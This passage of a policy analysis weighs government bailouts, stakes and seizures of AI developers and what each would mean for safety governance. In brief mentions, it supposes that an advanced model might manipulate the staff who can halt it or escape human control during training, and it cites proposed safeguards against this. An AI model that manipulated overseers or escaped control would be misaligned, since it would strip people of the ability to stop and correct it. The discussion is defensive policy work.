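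China's government could take over an AI company much more easily than the U.S. government could, but The Cairo Review argues that it has less need to. Beijing already influences developers through cybersecurity reviews, model registration, government purchasing and informal instructions. It can also influence who gets computing power, because state-owned companies are building large data centers.

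A small shareholding can be part of the same system. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained a seat on the subsidiary's board.

Chinese leaders also have economic reasons for restraint. They want AI to spread through industry and public services, and the best developers are private firms that compete for engineers. Researchers could leave a nationalized laboratory, and its managers might pay more attention to officials than to customers. A 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private companies in the economy.

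According to The Cairo Review, Beijing might go further if an indispensable company resisted its guidance, if a model caused a serious security or political incident, or if there were a threat of war over Taiwan. It might also act if American developers crossed a dangerous threshold first, or if Chinese developers moved their computing abroad. Even then, officials would probably begin with stricter licenses and a larger Communist Party presence inside the company.

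China is closer than the United States to controlling its AI developers, but not necessarily closer to owning them. The distinction matters because officials in Washington may treat Chinese companies as already nationalized and use that to justify taking more control at home. Chinese analysts draw a similar conclusion from the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

### What a takeover would cost

Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* that a price of $78 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion, counting employees' stock options and restricted shares. That implies about 18 billion shares, which were worth about $1.65 trillion at the December 4 closing price of $91.88. OpenAI's current funding round values it at $1.25 trillion.

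| Billions of dollars | Anthropic, December 4 | Anthropic after a 90% fall | OpenAI, current round | OpenAI after a 90% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,650 | 165 | 1,250 | 125 |
| Half | 825 | 82.5 | 625 | 62.5 |
| A tenth | 165 | 16.5 | 125 | 12.5 |

Buying even a tenth of OpenAI at current prices would cost two and a half times as much as the General Motors rescue. If OpenAI's price fell by 90 percent, buying half of it would cost only about a quarter more than the rescue.

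These figures are rough. Leaving out options and restricted shares would reduce Anthropic's value to about $1.2 trillion. The cost would also depend heavily on the date of purchase, because the share price is volatile. EconoTimes reports that the shares traded above $110 on December 1, and two days later they closed at about $83, which cut the cost of buying the whole company by almost $500 billion. A buyer would normally have to offer more than the market price, and if the government's own threats had pushed that price down, the owners would ask a court to ignore the fall.

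A rescuer would more likely buy new shares, so that the money went to the company rather than its existing shareholders. OpenAI expects to use up about $40 billion of cash in 2027. If the government supplied all of it at today's valuation of about $1,250 billion, it would own about 3 percent of the company (40 ÷ 1,290, counting the new money). If the valuation first fell by 90 percent, the same $40 billion would buy about 24 percent (40 ÷ 165), and officials could also demand a veto or board seats.

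The shares might still cost a government less than the company's computing commitments. Dina puts Anthropic's commitments at nearly $900 billion, more than five times what the whole company would cost after a 90 percent fall in its value. A government that bought the shares would inherit those commitments, although it could cancel some of them. It would have good reason to wait for a bankruptcy and buy the assets without the debts, as Britain did with Rolls-Royce, but the researchers might leave before the sale.

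### The likeliest outcomes

Control without ownership is the most likely outcome over the next few years, and it has already begun. Officials will probably continue to review new models and restrict some of them, while private shareholders keep the profits and bear the losses. A law that gave an agency clear authority over releases would help this arrangement last. It might also make a takeover less likely, because officials would not have to improvise in a crisis.

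Small public stakes come next. Trump has endorsed the idea, OpenAI has offered 5 percent, and Intel provides a model.

If the government does take over an AI developer, the most likely form is a mixed case, which involves both financial trouble and a security interest. Either one alone seldom leads to a takeover. A failing developer with good competitors can go through bankruptcy, as WorldCom did, while a healthy one is expensive and can fight in court. When a developer is failing and the military needs it, the shares are cheap, the owners are willing to sell, and Congress has a better reason to pay than saving investors. The government would probably lend money in return for a veto and some shares, as it did at Chrysler and General Motors. However, Iridium shows that a large enough contract might make such a deal unnecessary.

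A purely financial rescue is less likely, because private buyers are rich and a bailout would be unpopular. It would become more likely if several developers and their lenders got into trouble at once. Early signs would include a failed funding round, another delay to OpenAI's stock-market listing, or cloud companies accepting shares instead of rent. A request from data-center lenders for federal guarantees would be a stronger sign, though the government could rescue the lenders and let the developers fail.

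The forced takeover of a solvent developer is the least likely of these outcomes in peacetime. A war with China could quickly change that, since wars produced nearly all the historical seizures. So could a model that gave its owner a large military advantage and no competitor could match for a year or more. A seizure would be much easier to carry out if Congress restored the Defense Production Act's lapsed power to requisition property, or set aside money to compensate developers' owners. Rules requiring most of a developer's researchers to hold security clearances would be a subtler sign that the government was preparing to run the work itself.

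## What each route implies for AI safety governance

State control of an AI developer would affect safety governance, meaning the rules, powers and institutions that determine how people test, secure, release or stop dangerous AI systems. Either a bailout or a seizure could make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on its terms.

### Six questions about control

The table gives the likely answers if nobody negotiates anything better beforehand. The last column covers the current arrangement in the United States, where officials influence developers without owning them.

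| Question | Rescue | Strategic takeover | Control without ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt training or release? | The managers, unless the aid agreement gives officials a veto | The president or the agency in charge | The managers; officials have blocked releases, but no law clearly lets them stop training |
| What does the state get to see? | The accounts | Potentially everything, including unreleased models | Mostly what companies submit before a release |
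| What does the new owner want? | Its money back | An advantage over rival states | There is no new owner, and shareholders want profit |
| Who regulates the owner? | Agencies of the same government | Perhaps nobody outside the project | Officials without a clear legal mandate |
| Do outside testers keep access? | Only if the company or the agreement allows it | Only those with security clearances | As long as the company and the government both allow it |
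| Do safety staff stay? | Some leave before the rescue | Some leave over secrecy or military work, while others join out of duty | Most stay, but managers set their budget |

The answers for a rescue depend most on the terms of the deal, since a lender has no automatic say over a borrower's products. The first two questions are also linked, because officials who do not know what the company is training can make little use of a power to halt training.

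### What a rescuer can ask for

A developer that will run out of cash within days will accept conditions that a healthy one would fight in court. Chrysler let a federal board read all its documents and block its larger contracts. An AI developer might agree to reserve a share of its computing power for safety research, seek approval before its largest training runs, and let government testers examine its unreleased models.

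The government's bargaining power in a bailout does not last. Chrysler ended the federal loan guarantee board's supervision by repaying its guaranteed loans in 1983. Safety conditions would have to be written into something more durable than a loan agreement, such as the company's charter or the terms of a golden share.

Officials also have to think of safety conditions before they negotiate a rescue. The government's controls over Lockheed covered dividends, mergers and new ventures, as one would expect from a board of financial officials. If officials negotiated an AI developer's rescue over a weekend, they would probably limit executive pay and ignore training runs, unless somebody had already drafted the safety terms.

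A rescue could also remove existing protections. OpenAI has public-interest obligations that its competitors do not (analysis in Fortune, 2026). If a bankruptcy plan canceled the old shares, OpenAI's nonprofit would probably lose its control of the board. The rescuer would have to restore the nonprofit's role or replace it with another check on the managers.

### How a rescue could make AI less safe

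A company that is short of money tends to cut whatever brings in no revenue. The railroads that became Conrail had put off maintaining their track. An AI developer might cut security, pre-release testing, or research on controlling its models. Cutting safety research would save little on wages, but it would free computers to serve paying customers. By the time officials imposed strict conditions, the staff who could meet them might have left. However, a developer that had stopped training new models to save money would also have stopped some of its most dangerous work.

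The officials who run a rescue usually know more about finance than about the product, and may leave the managers alone. Some General Motors employees knew throughout federal ownership that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a moving car and disable its airbags. The company began recalling the cars in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares. A compensation fund later attributed 124 deaths to the defect. The car-safety regulator had also missed it, so a more active owner might not have found it.

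A government that owns part of an AI developer could also lose money by regulating it. In *The Shareholder's Brake*, newsletter writer scenarica argues that this makes AI different from banks and carmakers. A bank's regulator and shareholders both want it to be solvent, but an AI regulator must sometimes hold back a profitable product. If the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI at its current valuation, a delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the public about $6 billion on paper. Nat Purser of the digital-rights group Public Knowledge warned of "substantial conflicts of interest" if the government became both shareholder and regulator, according to WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026).

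Private shareholders also benefit from early sales, and the government has more reason than they do to be careful because it would pay for much of the damage from a serious accident. But when a delay lowers the share price, officials see the loss immediately and can't identify any accident that the delay prevented. The conflict would be smaller if the officials who managed the shares had no say over safety decisions.

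An accident could also make a rescue necessary. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would have bankrupted most AI start-ups, leaving victims with only partial compensation. Anthropic is now worth far more than the roughly $60 billion the paper assumed, and could probably raise the money. $20 billion is about half the cash OpenAI expects to use in 2027. After an accident, officials would have public support for strict safety terms. They might also want to limit the victims' claims so the company could survive, much as Congress limited the liability of reactor owners in 1957.

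### What a strategic takeover could improve

The clearest gain is better protection against theft. Officials in Washington worry that foreign adversaries will steal model weights, possibly with help from insiders (Insurance Journal, 2026). The most alarming account is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists. Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. They also describe a roughly $20,000 attack that could disable a multibillion-dollar facility for six months, although the fix costs only a few hundred thousand dollars.

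Many of their sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the claims, and they acknowledge that most developers have improved their security somewhat. Governments also lose secrets. In 2016 an unknown group began publishing hacking tools it had obtained from the National Security Agency. But intelligence agencies know more than any company about how foreign spies work. Governments could share much of that knowledge without owning the developer, but ownership would also let them insist that the company act on it.

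A takeover could also reduce racing between American companies. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful competitor. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that Anthropic's safety policy at the time let it lower its safeguards if such a competitor got ahead. A single government project could set one threshold for stopping and apply it to all its work. But a takeover would reduce racing only if the government took over every leading developer or restricted the others' computing power. Otherwise, the remaining companies would keep racing, and the government would be racing too.

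The third gain is that the head of a state project could order a halt to a training run without first finding a law that covered it or waiting for a court.

### Dangers of a state project

Barnett and Scher compare a US national project with lightly regulated private development. They rate the risk that criminals or terrorists will misuse AI as low under a national project and high under private development. They rate the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime as high under a national project and medium under private development. They consider the risk of losing control of AI high in both cases. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they show the main tradeoff. A national project can limit who has access to dangerous models, but it does not solve the technical problem of controlling them.

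Secrecy makes that problem harder to solve. If the government classified a developer's research, most outside experts could no longer check the developer's safety claims, and employees could go to prison for publishing a warning. Harris and Harris blacked out parts of their discussion of how to control superintelligent AI. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a description of how to defeat a safeguard can help an attacker. But a project could protect its model weights and still publish its safety standards and a summary of each accident.

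Military needs might also take priority over safety. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon two uses of Claude, but if the Pentagon owned the developer, nobody outside the government could refuse any use. Supporters of state control can answer that elected officials have a better claim than company executives to decide how the military operates. That is a good argument for laws on military AI, but a weaker one for letting a single department write the rules, run the laboratory and use the product.

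A project could intensify the race with China. Harris and Harris want the United States to slow Chinese AI development, including through offensive operations. They admit that this could escalate the conflict, but argue that a private company close to building superintelligence would provoke the same response. They may be right about the last stage of the race, but before then, an openly military program would give Chinese leaders more reason to start their own.

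Even a project that controlled its AI perfectly would concentrate power. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee with a four-year term could become more powerful than any leader in history. The head of a private developer could gain enormous power too, but would not also command an army or police force.

### Two designs for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should create a central project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but proposes safeguards in case it does. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas.

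Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, much as any worker at a Toyota plant can stop the production line. They would contact a designated colleague, who would carry out the order. That colleague would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff might have to justify the pause within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order an immediate halt. A disgruntled employee might misuse the power, but an hour's pause would do little harm to a training run that lasts for months.

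A board of civilian technical experts would decide whether work could resume. It would also have to approve each major step by a supermajority: starting the main training run, starting later training, using the model inside the project, and giving it access to more systems. Before each vote, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. If they could not, the project would have to stop there.

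Staff who disagreed with their managers could appeal anonymously to an expert panel through a representative, an idea Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate the probability of catastrophe at each step. Urgent warnings would go straight to the president through a system like the one American intelligence agencies adopted in 1959, which cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

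The design depends heavily on the board's independence. Hastings-Woodhouse models the board partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members the president appoints with the Senate's consent. That board can only make recommendations, so Congress would have to give the AI board binding powers. Even with those powers, the board might not be able to stop a president determined to continue a training run, who could try to dismiss its members. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whose term had not ended.

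The other difficulty is technical. Reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an advanced AI model. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that convincing safety cases may not be possible in time, so the project would probably have to pause if it followed its own rules.

Harris and Harris are more willing to accept risk for the sake of speed. Under their proposal, private companies would run the project day to day, and the Energy Department would supervise it. Investors would fund the development of more capable models and share the profits from those the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which Harris and Harris think investors have too little reason to fund. Government supervisors would speak directly to researchers, because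 officials and technical staff both complained that companies filter what the government hears.

Leaders responsible for strategy, security and AI control would each have to approve major decisions. An official with technical expertise would assess the risk of losing control of the models and would have some authority over their development and use. Once a model became persuasive enough, nobody would be allowed to use it alone.

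The two designs differ most in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Hastings-Woodhouse would make the project stop until its staff could show that continuing was safe. Harris and Harris also want the project to be able to halt, but they would weigh the danger against China's progress. Alignment researchers typically told them that the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI was between 10 and 80 percent. At those odds, a project that waited for proof of danger could easily stop too late.

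### Objections to any state ownership

Free-market groups reject both designs, along with smaller government stakes. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that public ownership would slow innovation, reward politically connected companies, weaken the United States against its rivals and threaten free speech. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

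A later essay from the R Street Institute gives three European examples. Deutsche Telekom, in which the German government kept a large stake, protected its old copper network while other countries built faster broadband. Airbus delivered its A380 airliner more than two years late, and the leaders of France and Germany negotiated over which country would lose more jobs. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion on extra Renault shares to defeat a proposal by the company's board.

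Governments in these cases used their shares for political ends, but state ownership does not always lead to decline. Airbus became a serious competitor to Boeing, and Rolls-Royce developed its most successful engine family largely under state ownership. If state ownership slowed AI development, people who fear that companies are moving too fast to test their models properly might welcome some delay.

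Thierer supports the charge of cronyism with the work of the economist Alfred Kahn, who described how regulators come to protect the companies they supervise. But Kahn was writing about private utilities, and the airlines he later helped to deregulate were also private. Cronyism is a real danger, but it applies to regulation as much as to state ownership.

The objection about speech is harder to answer. People increasingly rely on AI models for information, and a government with influence over a developer could press it to change what its models say about politics. The Trump administration has already used its influence over one company, keeping an unprofitable U.S. Steel plant open through its golden share. Full ownership would at least bring some constitutional limits. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that Amtrak is part of the government for First Amendment purposes, so it cannot censor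 as freely as a private company. However, courts also let the government choose its own message, and they might treat a state-owned model's answers as government speech. A small stake would probably give officials influence without triggering those limits, so the safest arrangement would be non-voting shares and a law against interfering with a model's answers.

R Street's objections go beyond ownership. In *The Fable Fiasco* (2026), it criticized the export controls on Anthropic's models, and it opposes the Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligent AI. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, likewise say that AI policy should not start by assuming that new government control is needed.

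An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that this light-touch approach leaves each company to decide whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos from the public, but another company with an equally dangerous model might release it widely or publish the weights, which nobody could then take back. The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that private owners should not control. Just Security's argument justifies public authority over releases, but the government does not need to own a company to forbid it to publish dangerous weights. Khanna (2026) similarly says in *Who should own AI?* that the state should be the referee instead of the main player.

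### What control without ownership leaves unsettled

The American government still has few of the rules it would need to oversee AI developers. In a June executive order, Trump told the Treasury and two security agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration completed its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. Developers outside the talks could not know what standard they would have to meet.

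In the meantime, officials have relied on individual deals. The government let Anthropic restore access to its models after the two sides agreed on commitments, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). A deal can be quick and closely tailored to one model, but competitors do not know whether they will get the same terms, and the next administration may ignore the deal.

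Outside testers' access to models also depends on politics. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies looked likely in September to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a leading government testing body. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release. It had withdrawn the request by mid-October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The US government was able to discourage independent testing without owning shares in either company.

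Voluntary commitments have since become more specific. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed a White House accord on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They have now agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of December, and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). This is progress, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks whose securities they rated paid them.

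Rules about releases also miss earlier dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that someone could steal or misuse a model that a developer uses only internally, and that a sufficiently capable model might escape human control during training. If officials first see a model 30 days before its release, the danger may have begun months earlier.

US states could fill some of these gaps, but California is still deciding how to implement its 2025 law on frontier AI, the subject of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would build on state laws, according to Khan (2026). OpenAI has an interest in shaping the rules it must follow, but its proposal at least gives Congress a text to amend.

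### Terms to prepare in advance

The most urgent term of a rescue is who takes custody of the model weights. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) says it may be hard to determine what a bankrupt AI company owns, because its systems combine its own code with licensed data, software and weights. Baker Donelson, another law firm, adds that a buyer may need consent or regulatory approval to take over those systems. Congress could require the court to appoint a custodian on the day the company files for bankruptcy. The custodian would keep the weights secure, pay the security staff before other creditors, and reject any buyer that could not protect the weights. Courts already do something similar when a hospital goes bankrupt, normally appointing an ombudsman to look after the patients' interests.

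Creditors would object that fewer bidders means a lower price. The government could answer that creditors have no right to profit from a sale that endangers the public, or it could compensate them. Settling this before lenders set their terms would be cheaper than arguing about it during a bankruptcy.

A standard aid agreement could make testing a condition of any loan or guarantee. It should cover models that the company uses only internally, protect the safety and security budget, and ensure access for qualified outside testers. It could also include retention pay for safety staff, because good testing depends on people who understand the models. These duties should continue after repayment and any sale, as Conrail's duty to maintain its track did for five years.

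To prepare for a strategic takeover, Congress could decide who may stop a training run and who must approve continuing it. It could also pay for outside testers' security clearances now, since clearances can take months. The testers could then start work on the first day, and the project could not use their lack of clearance as an excuse to exclude them.

In both cases the regulator should be separate from the owner. The Treasury or an independent fund could hold the shares, while another agency with its own budget and technical staff tested the models and enforced the rules. Habits formed under the Atomic Energy Commission's double role outlasted the commission, so the government would need to set up a new AI regulator, with people hired from outside the industry, before it became an owner.

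Control without ownership also needs a statute. Congress could replace individual deals with a published standard, require officials to give reasons for blocking a model, and let companies appeal quickly to a court. The regulator could choose the auditor, instead of leaving that choice to the developer, and bill the developer for the audit.

Every takeover should also have a fixed end date. A condition such as "until the emergency ends" is less safe, because officials can argue for years about whether it has been met. If the government needed more time, Congress could vote for another fixed period after hearing from the regulator. The law would also have to say what happens to copies of the weights. The return of an AI model is harder to verify than the return of a railroad, because the government could keep a copy. The developer could be sure that the government had deleted its copies only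 if an independent inspector had tracked every one from the start.
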